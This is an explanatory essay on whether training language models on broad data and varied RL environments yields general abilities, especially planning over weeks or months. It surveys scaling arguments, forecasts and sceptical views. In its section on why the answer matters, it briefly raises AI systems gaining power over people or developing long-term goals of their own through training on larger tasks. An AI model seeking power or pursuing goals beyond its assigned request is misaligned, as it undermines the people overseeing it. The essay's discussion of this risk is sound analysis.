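# Does training on broad real-world data produce general abilities, including long-term planning?

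## What transfer is, and why long tasks are the hard case

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training it receives passages drawn largely from the web and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. Developers set no separate exercises in translation, arithmetic or programming at this stage, yet the resulting models can do some of each. The sharpest disagreement about how far such abilities extend concerns planning, which means pursuing a goal over days or weeks, noticing that an approach has failed and changing course.

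### The basic terms

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a broad body of data. The next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard come from the same kind of training on a very small scale. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller, more specific body of data, much as a qualified cook spends two weeks learning one restaurant's menu.

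In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This requires no worked answers. Children learn to ride a bicycle in roughly this way. Nobody can tell them the right muscle movements, but they can easily tell staying upright from falling over. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, together with the scoring rule. For a chess program, it consists of the board, the rules and the final result. For a program that writes software, it may be a code repository with tests that the finished code has to pass.

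Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. For example, a Spanish speaker usually learns Italian faster than someone who speaks only English. A system can do many kinds of task without any of them helping the others. Gato, a single network that the laboratory DeepMind trained on video games, robot control and text, is an example. A commenter on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* (2022), a forum post, observed that DeepMind's own tests of transfer were mostly or entirely negative, and that the text data did not seem to improve anything else. If a robot arm had stacked blocks better because the network had also trained on text, that would have been evidence of transfer.

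In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Similarly, a guest who sees two jam jars labelled "plum, August" and "quince, October" can label a third without being taught how. The horizon of a task is its length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need, such as minutes to boil an egg or months to renovate a kitchen. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses human working time. Kwa explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that METR's "time horizon" refers to the human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can run unattended.

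### From a dataset for every task to one model for many

For most of the field's history, researchers who wanted one program to answer questions about a document and another to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones collected labelled examples for each task and trained two systems. Researchers adopted pre-training gradually. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes, they first used large bodies of text to learn numerical representations of single words, which they fed into systems built for one task. Later they fine-tuned the whole pre-trained model, so they no longer needed a new design for each task.

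*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) argued for text prediction as the common starting point because predicting text well requires a model to capture dependencies between distant words, the nested structure of sentences and their sentiment, which many other tasks also draw on. A few months later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). Unlabelled text is abundant but labelled data for any particular task is scarce, so they pre-trained the model on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it on each task. *BERT* (2018) extended the approach to a model that reads text in both directions, and again one pre-trained model served a broad set of tasks after fine-tuning.

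This was transfer, but every task still needed its own training set. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually meant thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set would learn accidental regularities in it, so a human-level score on the benchmark could overstate the model's real ability at the task.

OpenAI tried training GPT-2 without task-specific examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called existing systems "narrow experts" and looked for a model that would learn tasks from demonstrations occurring naturally in text. They trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages, then gave it a document followed by questions from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. They report that it scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures the overlap between a system's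 answers and the correct ones. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, without using the more than 127,000 training examples available for the task. The result was striking, but the performance was weak compared with the best systems of 2020, which scored more than 35 points higher.

GPT-3 closed much of that gap. It had 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. Brown and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning, using prompts that contained only an instruction ("zero-shot"), an instruction and one demonstration ("one-shot"), or an instruction and as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). Its scores on CoQA were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%, and the few-shot result was higher than any fine-tuned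 system had then reached without access to reference texts. Larger models also tended to gain more from demonstrations than smaller ones. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

Brown and colleagues point to repetition within documents to explain why predicting text might produce a skill like this. For example, if a web page lists English phrases with their French translations, a model that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better. Training therefore favours internal mechanisms that extract patterns from context. But Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Much of the dispute over general ability is about this distinction.

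Developers of current models still begin with broad pre-training. They then fine-tune on examples of instructions carried out well and apply RL in many environments, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers and software repositories with tests. Users write a request instead of collecting a dataset, but the work of preparing particular tasks remains, and since GPT-3 some of it has moved to developers, who now build environments. OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3 to unscramble words, one of the novel tasks on which Brown and colleagues tested it, but the developer of a current coding agent has very probably trained it to repair programs. The agent's success at repairing programs is therefore weaker evidence of what broad data alone can teach.

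### Why long tasks are different

Pre-training owes much of its power to the density of its feedback. For a passage of *n* words, the quantity that training reduces is

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, n,

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually stood in position t. Each term is a separate verdict on a separate prediction, and it arrives at once. A page of 500 words supplies 500 of them.

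Compare a project of three months, e.g. finding out why a factory's output has fallen and putting it right. An agent working on it would take thousands of actions, and the verdict that counts, whether output recovered, comes at the end. One attempt yields one verdict in three months. A developer could run a thousand attempts in parallel, but the verdicts would still take three months to arrive and the developer would need a thousand factories. Nor does a single verdict identify the actions that deserve the credit. Perhaps the decisive step was an interview in the first week, and everything after it was routine. (Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model expresses this cost as an "effective horizon length", the amount of experience behind one useful training signal.)

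A developer can reduce the problem by scoring intermediate stages, or by replacing the factory with a faster simulation. But scoring an intermediate stage requires somebody who can tell in week two whether the project is on course, and that judgement is a large part of long-horizon planning. A model trained in a simulation can learn only what the builders put into the simulation.

A model might instead learn from records of people carrying out long projects, but the web holds the finished work more often than the full record of decisions behind it. A published scientific paper usually omits the experiments its authors abandoned and their decisions to abandon them. A company's annual report gives the outcome of a strategy but seldom the alternatives the board rejected. Exceptions include the change histories of open-source software, public mailing lists and some diaries, and a model trained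 on the whole web will have seen many of these. But they cover some kinds of work far better than others, and even a detailed change history leaves out most of what the programmer was thinking.

Training directly on long tasks is thus slow and expensive, and existing examples are patchy. This gives laboratories a reason to hope that planning learned on shorter tasks or from text will carry over to long ones.

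Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a reason to think that it might. He told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), that people mean several things by general intelligence: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. Ngo thinks these abilities are connected. Memorised rules of thumb can be enough in a narrow domain, but when the domain is wide, the data scarce or the task long, a system has to get more out of limited experience. If that is right, GPT-3's progress at learning from a few examples should be relevant to long tasks as well. The argument suggests why memorisation will not suffice for a six-month project, but it is not conclusive, because a system could move beyond memorisation in one of these respects and still be poor in another.

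### Does planning come "for free"?

In 2022 a participant in an online exchange about AI forecasts asked whether long-term agentic planning, in which a system acts on its own plans, comes "for free" from competence on short tasks. The exchange centred on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biological quantities as yardsticks to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Under the "lifetime anchor", training needs about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Other estimates in the report allow for much more, partly because long tasks yield little feedback. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that the decision to measure progress in computation had held up well, even though the forecast had gone wrong.

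The participant's main point was that a model's progress on exam questions or a wider range of short tasks isn't evidence that human-level AI is close. Someone who thinks planning takes a lot of resources to develop would also expect rapid success on short tasks, followed by a longer wait for systems that can run a project. According to the participant, many people took each impressive new result as a sign that human-level AI was close, as if the only alternative were a stall in progress.

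It would settle the question, or at least help, if models generalised from shorter to longer tasks, e.g. from single steps of reasoning to many, with unexpectedly little fine-tuning. The participant admitted that this is hard to turn into a test. People who think planning takes a lot of training also expect some generalisation, so models would have to generalise more than they expected, and Bio Anchors contains no predictions about systems well below human level to check against. Another participant offered the increasing returns from prompting models to reason in several written steps as one weak sign that planning takes little training.

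The original participant defended the opposite view by appealing to evolution. If long-term planning followed easily from simpler skills, we might expect bees and mice to have evolved it. The participant conceded that evolution and engineers work under different constraints, and a respondent added that language models encounter far more diverse data than any animal does. The analogy gives some reason for doubt, but measuring what trained models do as tasks get longer would be much better evidence.

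The condition "without much fine-tuning" has become more important since 2022. If a developer has used RL to train a model on tasks lasting several hours, the model's success on such tasks shows that this training works, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have developed the ability without it.

### Why the answer matters

If long-term planning emerges without being trained for directly, a developer trying to build a better question-answerer or coding assistant may end up with a capable long-term agent without intending to, and perhaps without testing for one. If planning has to be trained, it should develop more slowly and be easier to notice, because somebody must build the long environments and pay for the long attempts. Developers would also have more choice about whether to build it, though they would not necessarily refrain. Ngo expected a push towards increasingly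 autonomous systems, and agreed with Filan that a developer whose AI could plan a year ahead might matter far more to the world than rivals whose systems could plan only a month or two ahead.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Ngo expected AI to outdo people at tasks that take five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before it could handle tasks that take six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company. Ngo also hoped that AI would surpass people at useful work, including AI safety research, before it surpassed them at gaining power. If AI became good at short tasks long before it became good at long ones, there would be time to use it for that research. But Ngo guessed that the gap might not be long, because each tenfold increase in task length seemed likely to be about as hard as the one before. Going from a week to a couple of months, for example,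 should not be much harder than going from a day to a week.

Training on longer tasks may also affect a system's goals. In a later discussion on *rohinmshah's Shortform*, one participant thought AIs trained on short tasks were less likely than newly hired people to have long-term goals of their own. Another agreed that Anthropic's model Claude gave little thought to whether it was leaving messy code for the next programmer, because it had never had to, but expected that coding agents would soon need to consider this to do well on larger tasks. Concern for the state of a codebase next month is harmless in itself, but it extends beyond the immediate request, and ordinary commercial training on larger tasks would encourage it.

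Researchers give three broad answers to where long-term planning will come from. Some think prediction is enough, because to predict broad enough data well, a model must learn the general abilities that produced it, including planning. Others think prediction supplies the knowledge, and RL across varied enough environments will turn that knowledge into a general skill at pursuing goals, including goals more distant than any in training. Sceptics think neither is enough, because what models learn stays close to what they trained on. They expect planning over months to require its own training on long tasks or a different kind of system.

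## The case that breadth of training produces general ability, planning included

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which Gwern Branwen wrote in the months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, makes the best-known argument that training a model to predict data is enough to produce general ability. Branwen had expected the gains from larger models to start shrinking at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size, and performance was still improving at about the rate researchers had forecast from smaller models. Branwen concluded in favour of the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

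### What is left to learn after the easy patterns

Branwen measures a model's progress in bits per character. If the model gave probability p to the character that came next, its error on that character is log₂(1/p) bits. A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to each of the 256 values a byte can take, so its error is always log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

Training first removes the errors that are easiest to fix. A model soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters, which lowers the error to about 5 bits. Learning vocabulary and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4 bits, though the output is still gibberish. The model then learns associations between words, such as that a passage about Jefferson may well mention Washington. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, a sample can pass for human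 writing for a few sentences. These figures are rough, but the order of the stages is plausible.

After that, progress is slow, because the remaining errors are rare and often depend on words a long way back. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit of error, which spread over the sentence's 73 characters is about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the score. Branwen estimates that forgetting someone died ten sentences ago adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

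People guessing upcoming characters reach an error of about 0.7 bits, which Branwen put at more than 0.4 bits below the models' error. Branwen argues that nearly everything we would call understanding lies in that gap, including knowing that ice cream hardens in a freezer and seeing how a paragraph leads towards an essay's conclusion. Once a model has gained all it can from better spelling, it can reduce its error further only by capturing what produced the text, which was mostly people reasoning about the world.

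Branwen compares this with differences between people. Almost everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it. The differences show in rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put somebody in prison. A small average improvement can therefore matter a great deal if it improves those rare decisions.

This argument has a gap. A model could match the human average by being much better than people at the easy part, such as recalling names and dates, but worse at the hard part. Branwen's conclusion is safer for a model that predicts as well as a person on every passage, which is a much stronger condition than an equal average.

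### Why variety works against memorising

A network can also reduce its error by memorising. Branwen accepts that memorised answers are quicker to learn than a general method and take up less space when there is little data. A network can probably store tens of thousands of additions in the space it would need for a general method of adding. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and sums appear all over the web, in invoices and league tables as well as in arithmetic lessons. Storing more answers takes more space, while the general method stays the same size. Eventually the general method becomes the simplest way to predict the data, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly.

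Something similar should happen with whole tasks. If the web contained only a few kinds of task, a network could learn each one separately. Since it contains endless slight variations, the network predicts better if it learns a general way to work out a task from its context. This is how Branwen explains GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt. It also means that variety matters as well as quantity, because training on a million more pages of tide tables would mainly make the network better at memorizing tides. Branwen mentions a parallel from video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

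If this is right, it should apply to plans too. Text on the web is full of people trying to achieve something, and no network could store every plan they might make. A network would do better to represent what a person wants and believes, and work out the next step from that.

### Predicting someone who has a plan

Branwen's hardest example is a dinner where a dozen people compete for power as they talk. A smaller dinner can show how this works. Suppose that in a novel Anna wants to stop her father from leaving the family firm to her cousin Viktor. In chapter two she finds out that Viktor, who says he ran the Lisbon office for three years, hardly ever went there. In chapter five she invites a retired diplomat who lived in Lisbon, seats him opposite Viktor and asks him which restaurants he misses. Then Anna turns to Viktor, and the model has to predict what she says.

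A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together would predict a remark about the soup. To predict that Anna will ask Viktor for his own favourite restaurant, a model has to connect a discovery in chapter two with a seating plan in chapter five. It also has to represent what Anna wants, what she knows, and what Viktor doesn't realise she knows. If the diplomat had cancelled that afternoon, a good model would predict that Anna would look for another way to expose Viktor, which requires keeping track of her goal separately from the steps she has chosen.

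Suppose the first model gives Anna's question a probability of 1 in 500 and the second gives it 1 in 20. The second model saves log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, which is roughly 0.0002 bits per character over a chapter of 20,000 characters. This is a tiny gain for a lot of understanding, which suggests that a model would learn to follow plans late in training and only from a very large amount of text.

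Making a plan is harder than following Anna's, which the novelist has already invented. However, a language model writes by choosing from its own predictions, so if it can predict what a capable planner would do next, it can also produce that step itself. A discussion prompted by Steven Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) includes a simple example. A pre-trained model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. That is only text, but if a developer connects the model to tools that let it act, the same prediction can lead to an action that serves a goal. The argument from prediction to planning applies this reasoning to a project plan.

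The step from predicting to acting is harder than it looks. During training, the model always continues from what a person wrote. When it acts, it continues from its own earlier output, including its mistakes, and people's writing gives it little practice in recovering from those. A model might therefore follow Anna perfectly and still go wrong when carrying out its own plan.

Branwen also had doubts, and wrote that the case for pre-training was "logically impeccable" but felt like a magic trick before GPT-3. A perfect predictor would have to understand everything, but a real model might need more text than exists, or keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of when the new abilities would appear, or who could tell which ones a further drop in prediction error would bring. GPT-3 showed that one general ability, learning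 from examples in the prompt, appears in a model that is affordable to train, but not how large a model would have to be to plan, or whether any size would be enough.

### A perfect predictor of the web

The main objection to this view, as one researcher put it in 2025, is that a perfect predictor of web text still only predicts web text. For example, a model might somehow work out how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. If someone then prompted it with "The solution to alignment is", the most likely continuation would be another paragraph about how hard alignment is, because the model would also have learned that nobody has solved it and that people constantly write about the difficulty. Further training on the web would only make that continuation more likely.

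Cleverer prompts don't help much. If a passage on today's web claims to come from a textbook of 2050, its writer was most likely discussing prompts or posting on an unusual forum. Fine-tuning the model on questions and answers makes it predict someone who answers questions rather than a miscellaneous web author, but that person doesn't know the solution either. For a long time, a model becomes more accurate as it gets better at predicting the web, but eventually it can predict the web better only by reproducing people's errors more faithfully.

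The same researcher pointed out that many different accounts of how people think are consistent with the same web pages, and a model that only reads cannot run experiments to choose between them. This matters particularly for planning, because published work often leaves out the attempts that people abandoned. A model might learn what successful projects look like once they are finished, but learn very little about how people decided what to do partway through.

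The best reply is that a model can learn something without being likely to output it. In the alignment example, the model has already learned the answer through prediction, and some other kind of training might get the model to output it. The objection is also much stronger against superhuman ability than against planning. Many people who write on the web have run a three-month project, though none has solved alignment, and their habits of thought affected what they wrote. A model that predicts all of their writing may even combine knowledge that no single author had. The researcher who made the objection granted that the mental processes behind the web's text might be enough for human-level AI, but was unsure whether a model could recover them from the text.

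Prediction might teach a model how people plan and still leave it unlikely to plan well when someone asks it to. This reply doesn't solve the problem of the missing records. Anyone who makes it also has to give up the claim that prediction is enough by itself, because the model needs a second stage of training to draw out what it learned in the first.

### Concepts first, behaviour afterwards

The second form of the view depends on the claim that most of the effort of learning to act in a complicated world goes into acquiring the relevant concepts, and that once a model has them, shaping its behaviour takes comparatively little effort. Similarly, someone who has read a great deal about sailing will be clumsy on a first outing but will probably learn faster than someone who has read nothing about it.

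The history of RL gives this some support. An agent that starts from nothing acts at random, and in a rich setting random actions almost never achieve anything worth rewarding. Researchers tried building models of the world by hand to help, but these left out too many of the concepts that mattered. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets a reward only if every step is right:

- With a 10% chance of getting each step right, the agent succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never.
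- With a 70% chance, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, often enough for RL to have something to reinforce.
- With a 95% chance, it succeeds in 36% of attempts.

If pre-training can take an agent from the first case to the second, RL has a realistic chance of taking it to the third. Byrnes uses the 10% and 95% figures to argue that RL can turn constant failure into frequent success without giving a model any new way to solve the problem. That improvement may be enough for someone who wants an agent that finishes long tasks.

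Byrnes also argues that an hour of computing spent on prediction gives a model orders of magnitude more information than an hour spent on RL, because prediction gets feedback on every word and RL only on whole attempts.

Readers asked whether the amount of information was the right thing to measure. A model can do without knowing a bakery's speciality, whereas a better habit of checking its work would help with almost everything and might not take many more bits to store. One reader pointed out that an entire RL training program fits in 500 lines of code. Another asked why companies would devote roughly a fifth of their training compute to RL (the figure is a guess) if it taught so little. Byrnes replied that RL makes a small change that companies care about, and that nobody knows a cheaper way to get it in a leading model. This fits the concepts-first argument quite well, since the argument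 requires only that a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

But in the same discussion Byrnes gives the opinion, without defending it there, that language models will never be able to do a certain kind of "figuring things out" that people do over long periods. So one can accept that pre-training supplies most of what a model knows and still doubt that RL will turn it into a general planner.

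In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues dispute that RL should wait until after pre-training. They gave language models algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning overfitted to their training data and showed limited transfer. They propose using rewards during pre-training. If concepts learned from text remain tied to their original contexts, RL at the end may come too late to make them general.

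DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned concepts from rewards alone, and went far beyond what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. But a Go program can play against itself millions of times under exact rules with a clear winner, and nobody has a simulator like that for running a company. Outside games, training on text first and then on rewards still looks more practical.

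### From many environments to general agency

If RL can easily shape a model, that would explain how it makes the model good at the tasks in its environments. General agency needs a further argument, much like Branwen's about arithmetic. A model that trains in ten environments can learn a separate set of tricks for each, but with ten thousand it may do better to learn the habits that nearly all of them reward, such as checking whether an action worked before taking the next one. Branwen quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose group found that agents with memory learned how to learn when they trained by RL on a series of related tasks. Botvinick thought this was bound to happen in any such system. DeepMind (2021) later described agents that trained on a vast range of games and used general tactics, such as experimenting, in games they had never seen.

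People were making this prediction about language models by 2025. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) argued that RL would make models reliable in particular environments but that they would fail outside them. One participant in a discussion of the post agreed with Ruthenis that the ability to watch was staying on course through a long, complicated task, which the participant called "general-purpose long-horizon agency". But the participant thought models had probably been improving at this for several years and would keep improving, because training in many diverse environments should produce transfer and general agentic skills. The participant gave even odds that AI would be able to do the job of a really good software engineer at a leading AI company by some time in 2028. Ruthenis also expected some transfer, but only to agents with a fixed horizon.

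Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most detailed version of the same expectation in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They write for Mechanize, a company that works on RL environments. They think RL in mid-2025 resembled language modelling before GPT-3, because laboratories trained models on narrow tasks in specialised environments and performance dropped quickly outside them. They predict that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, as GPT-3 did after training on varied text.

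Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the scale on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers trained it by RL on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. The RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A laboratory that wanted to use as much computation for RL as for pre-training a leading model would need about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more. If it repeated each task about as often as DeepSeek did, it would need tasks that would take a person some 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues think 10,000 years is the right order of magnitude, and they estimate that the video game GTA V took about that much human effort to make.

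Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch, so Barnett and colleagues suggest using software that already exists. In "replication training", a model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically, which can be checked against the original. A large program might take a human developer months to reproduce, so the model would have to notice and recover from its own earlier mistakes, practice that web text seldom provides. However, the tests take a lot of engineering, and programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly in their ordinary work.

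The company has an obvious interest in this forecast, because demand for RL environments will rise if laboratories believe it, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs working on them. But Barnett and colleagues also admit that they doubt replication training will lead to the automation of all work, because an AI that can complete a complicated program from a precise specification may still be poor at management and at planning outside software. Even their optimistic forecast therefore stops short of general long-term planning, which they leave to a later method that nobody has yet described.

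Sales of environments can't show whether the forecast is right, because buyers don't always use them for RL. One founder of a company that builds environments told Epoch AI, a research group, that labs trailing the leaders tended to be more interested in fine-tuning on examples of good performance. Another founder said it was hard to tell how customers used the product. A model trained on such examples is again learning by imitation, though in a more useful setting than the open web.

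Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) disputes the sudden jump that Mechanize's comparison with GPT-3 suggests. It argues that better environments probably already accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and early 2025, so further improvements should continue the trend. Companies also had plenty of room to spend more. For $1 billion, a company could buy ten million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. This objection is about the speed of progress and leaves open whether variety produces general skills, which could happen gradually.

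In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. Patel sees a contradiction here, arguing that if laboratories were close to an AI that learned as people do, they wouldn't need to train these skills one by one. A defender of broad training can fairly answer that the environments are there to produce the general learner, much as GPT-3 had to be trained on an enormous number of particular web pages before it could pick up a task from a few examples. But then each new skill should require fewer new environments than the last, and Patel is right if laboratories still need a new batch for every kind of office software.

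Adding more environments may also fail to teach long-term planning if all of them are short. Ten thousand environments could cover cookery, tax law and chemistry and still all finish within a day. Training in them would favor habits that work across subjects, but the model would never lose reward for a habit that breaks down in the third week. Branwen's argument applies to long-term planning only if the environments vary in length as well as subject, or if there is some reason to think that habits that work for a day also work for a month.

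### How to tell the two forms apart

If training on prediction is enough to produce planning, a model should plan better as its predictions improve, before any RL. Simple tools, such as a good prompt and a program that feeds the model's output back to it, should also be enough to bring out the ability. People tried this in early 2023 with AutoGPT, which used a language model to set itself tasks and carry them out. Ruthenis argues that if language models had contained even a little real autonomy, the crudest program of this kind would have revealed it. I don't think that follows, because a model that could plan but got each step right only 90% of the time would finish a 20-step task in just 12% of attempts. Still, AutoGPT's poor results are evidence against the strong claim that prediction alone yields a usable planner, at least for the models of that time.

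If models learn concepts from prediction and agency from RL, a pre-trained model may plan badly at first but improve a great deal after a comparatively small amount of RL. The same RL should help a model with poorer pre-training much less. With pre-training held constant, training in a greater variety of environments should also improve performance on kinds of task that none of those environments contain. Someone who thinks prediction is enough has no reason to expect this last result. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests that a similar observation could distinguish her view from a more sceptical one. She would look at how well training on games and simulated environments transfers to messier real-world tasks, such as booking flights.

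Laboratories' finished models cannot show which form is right, because they have been through both pre-training and RL. Testing this requires varying the two stages separately. According to Shen et al. (2026), researchers have seldom done so with large language models because pre-training data is so vast and uncontrolled that it is hard to tell which stage produced a given behaviour, and because systematic trials across both stages cost too much. As of July 2026, they considered it an open question how model size and data in pre-training affect the gains from RL.

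## The case that ability stays close to what was trained

Most sceptics accept that language models have improved a great deal and will keep improving, but they doubt that the improvement will spread from the tasks in training to projects that last for months. They give several reasons, often in the same post, but evidence against one may not weaken the others. For example, a model might have an excellent general method for pursuing goals and still fail as an office manager because it couldn't remember how the office works.

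### A horizon that grows only with more training

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis describes a language model as able to solve a scattered set of problems and others very similar to them. A model may do one task very well and fail at another that a person would find almost identical. This becomes a serious weakness over a long project, because the situation moves steadily further from anything the model has memorised. A programmer who starts with an ordinary web shop may, six months later, have a tangle of exceptions for particular suppliers that fits no memorised template.

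Ruthenis saw almost no progress on this between GPT-3.5 and the models of early 2025. Coding agents still broke down once the code became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. On this view, newer models just have more templates, so they take longer to fail.

In the discussion under the post, Ruthenis said that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had been expected to find a compact method of reasoning that would work at any length. Column addition is such a method, since a child who has practised it on three-digit numbers can also add twenty-digit ones. Instead the models seemed to have a fixed "reasoning horizon", and OpenAI had to scale up training from o1 to o3 to extend it. Ruthenis expects the same of agents, with each round of training lengthening the horizon slightly at a steeply, perhaps exponentially,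 rising cost.

How much this matters depends on how much more training each doubling of the horizon takes. Going from one working day to 64, or about three months, requires six doublings. If each doubling takes ten times as much training, the total increase is a millionfold. If each takes only twice as much, the increase is 64-fold. Ruthenis doesn't give a figure for the increase per doubling.

But a gradually lengthening horizon is weak evidence against a general method. A model that has such a method but makes a fatal slip on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If more training halves the rate of slips, that length rises to 138 steps. An observer would see a horizon that grows only with training, though the method never changed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to check whether models make isolated slips or lose track of the whole task. A fixed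 horizon could also be long enough for most purposes, since few jobs require anyone to follow a single plan for more than a year.

Branwen worried that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. One commenter on the post thought this was already happening, and expected developers to run out of text and computing power long before prediction forced a model to learn agency.

### Knowledge that builds up during a project

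Another participant in that discussion, apparently Byrnes, was sceptical for a different reason. Anyone who founds a company or builds a large piece of software accumulates knowledge that isn't on any website, such as who can approve what, why the first supplier pulled out, and which part of the program breaks if the date format changes. Each piece makes sense only in light of others. A language model's weights stay the same while it works, so all of this has to fit into its context window, the text it can take in at once. The participant expected models to do worse, "now and forever", the more of this interlinked knowledge a task required.

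People absorb unfamiliar material more slowly than models in the first few minutes, but they keep improving for months. This would explain why models did well in programming contests, where the problem statement contains everything relevant, and less well on old codebases full of local peculiarities.

The participant conceded that future models would probably manage long tasks that don't depend on much accumulated knowledge. Suppose Alice is halfway through a long task when her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable person who knows nothing about it. If Bob can carry on after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes, the task is of this kind, however long it takes. Transcribing a county's parish registers may take ten years, for example, but a new transcriber could take over with little preparation. The participant thought such tasks wouldn't be enough for AI to transform the economy.

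Someone else in the discussion suspected they would be enough to speed up AI research considerably. But dividing a large project into pieces that a newcomer can take over requires skill, and Ruthenis pointed out that people in the middle of a task often can't tell what a successor will need to know. The transcriber who notices in the first month that one clerk's sevens look like ones, for example, has to realise that this is worth writing down.

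In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes describes a mechanism behind the argument. "Continual learning" means learning from experience on the job, as people do. Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

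The reason is that the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed. A reader has to understand what a matrix is before learning matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks this chain is too long for one pass through the stack. A human student avoids this problem because her brain changes as she studies, so in the third week she reads with concepts she learned in the first two. The model processes every token with the same weights. In Byrnes's view, notes don't help, because they are just more text for the model to process in the same way.

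The best answer in the discussion was that a model feeds each new token back into its lowest layers, which can then use what the highest layers just computed. A model could write several explanations of a matrix, identify one it could use, and continue from there. RL could reward it for writing useful notes. The participant who argued this agreed that models were bad at it and that learning it through RL might be very inefficient. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

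In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis later drew a similar distinction in mathematics. Language models contributed to a result as big as Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, before they produced even a small conceptual insight. Ruthenis takes this as a hint that the models may be unable to produce new concepts, or at least persistently bad at it. That judgement depends on what mathematicians count as a new concept, and one clear counterexample would seriously weaken it. The models' contribution also shows how far a system can get with existing concepts.

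Most long projects require learning much less than a new branch of mathematics. A warehouse manager has to learn which driver is unreliable and why nobody uses the second loading bay on Thursdays, and a model already has every concept involved. Notes might be enough for this even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra. The harder problem is the amount of information. Understanding AI's *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* puts the context window of leading models at around a million tokens, a limit that has barely moved in a couple of years. That is roughly 750,000 words. A job that involves reading and writing 10,000 words of email, notes and code a day would fill it in 75 working days. By then, if not sooner, a model has to work from summaries, and it loses whatever they omit unless it can look up the original.

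Developers are working on this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and better retrieval from long contexts will make this makeshift kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. To use notes well, a model must also ignore some of them. When given an irrelevant note about an apple, Anthropic's Claude didn't mention it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

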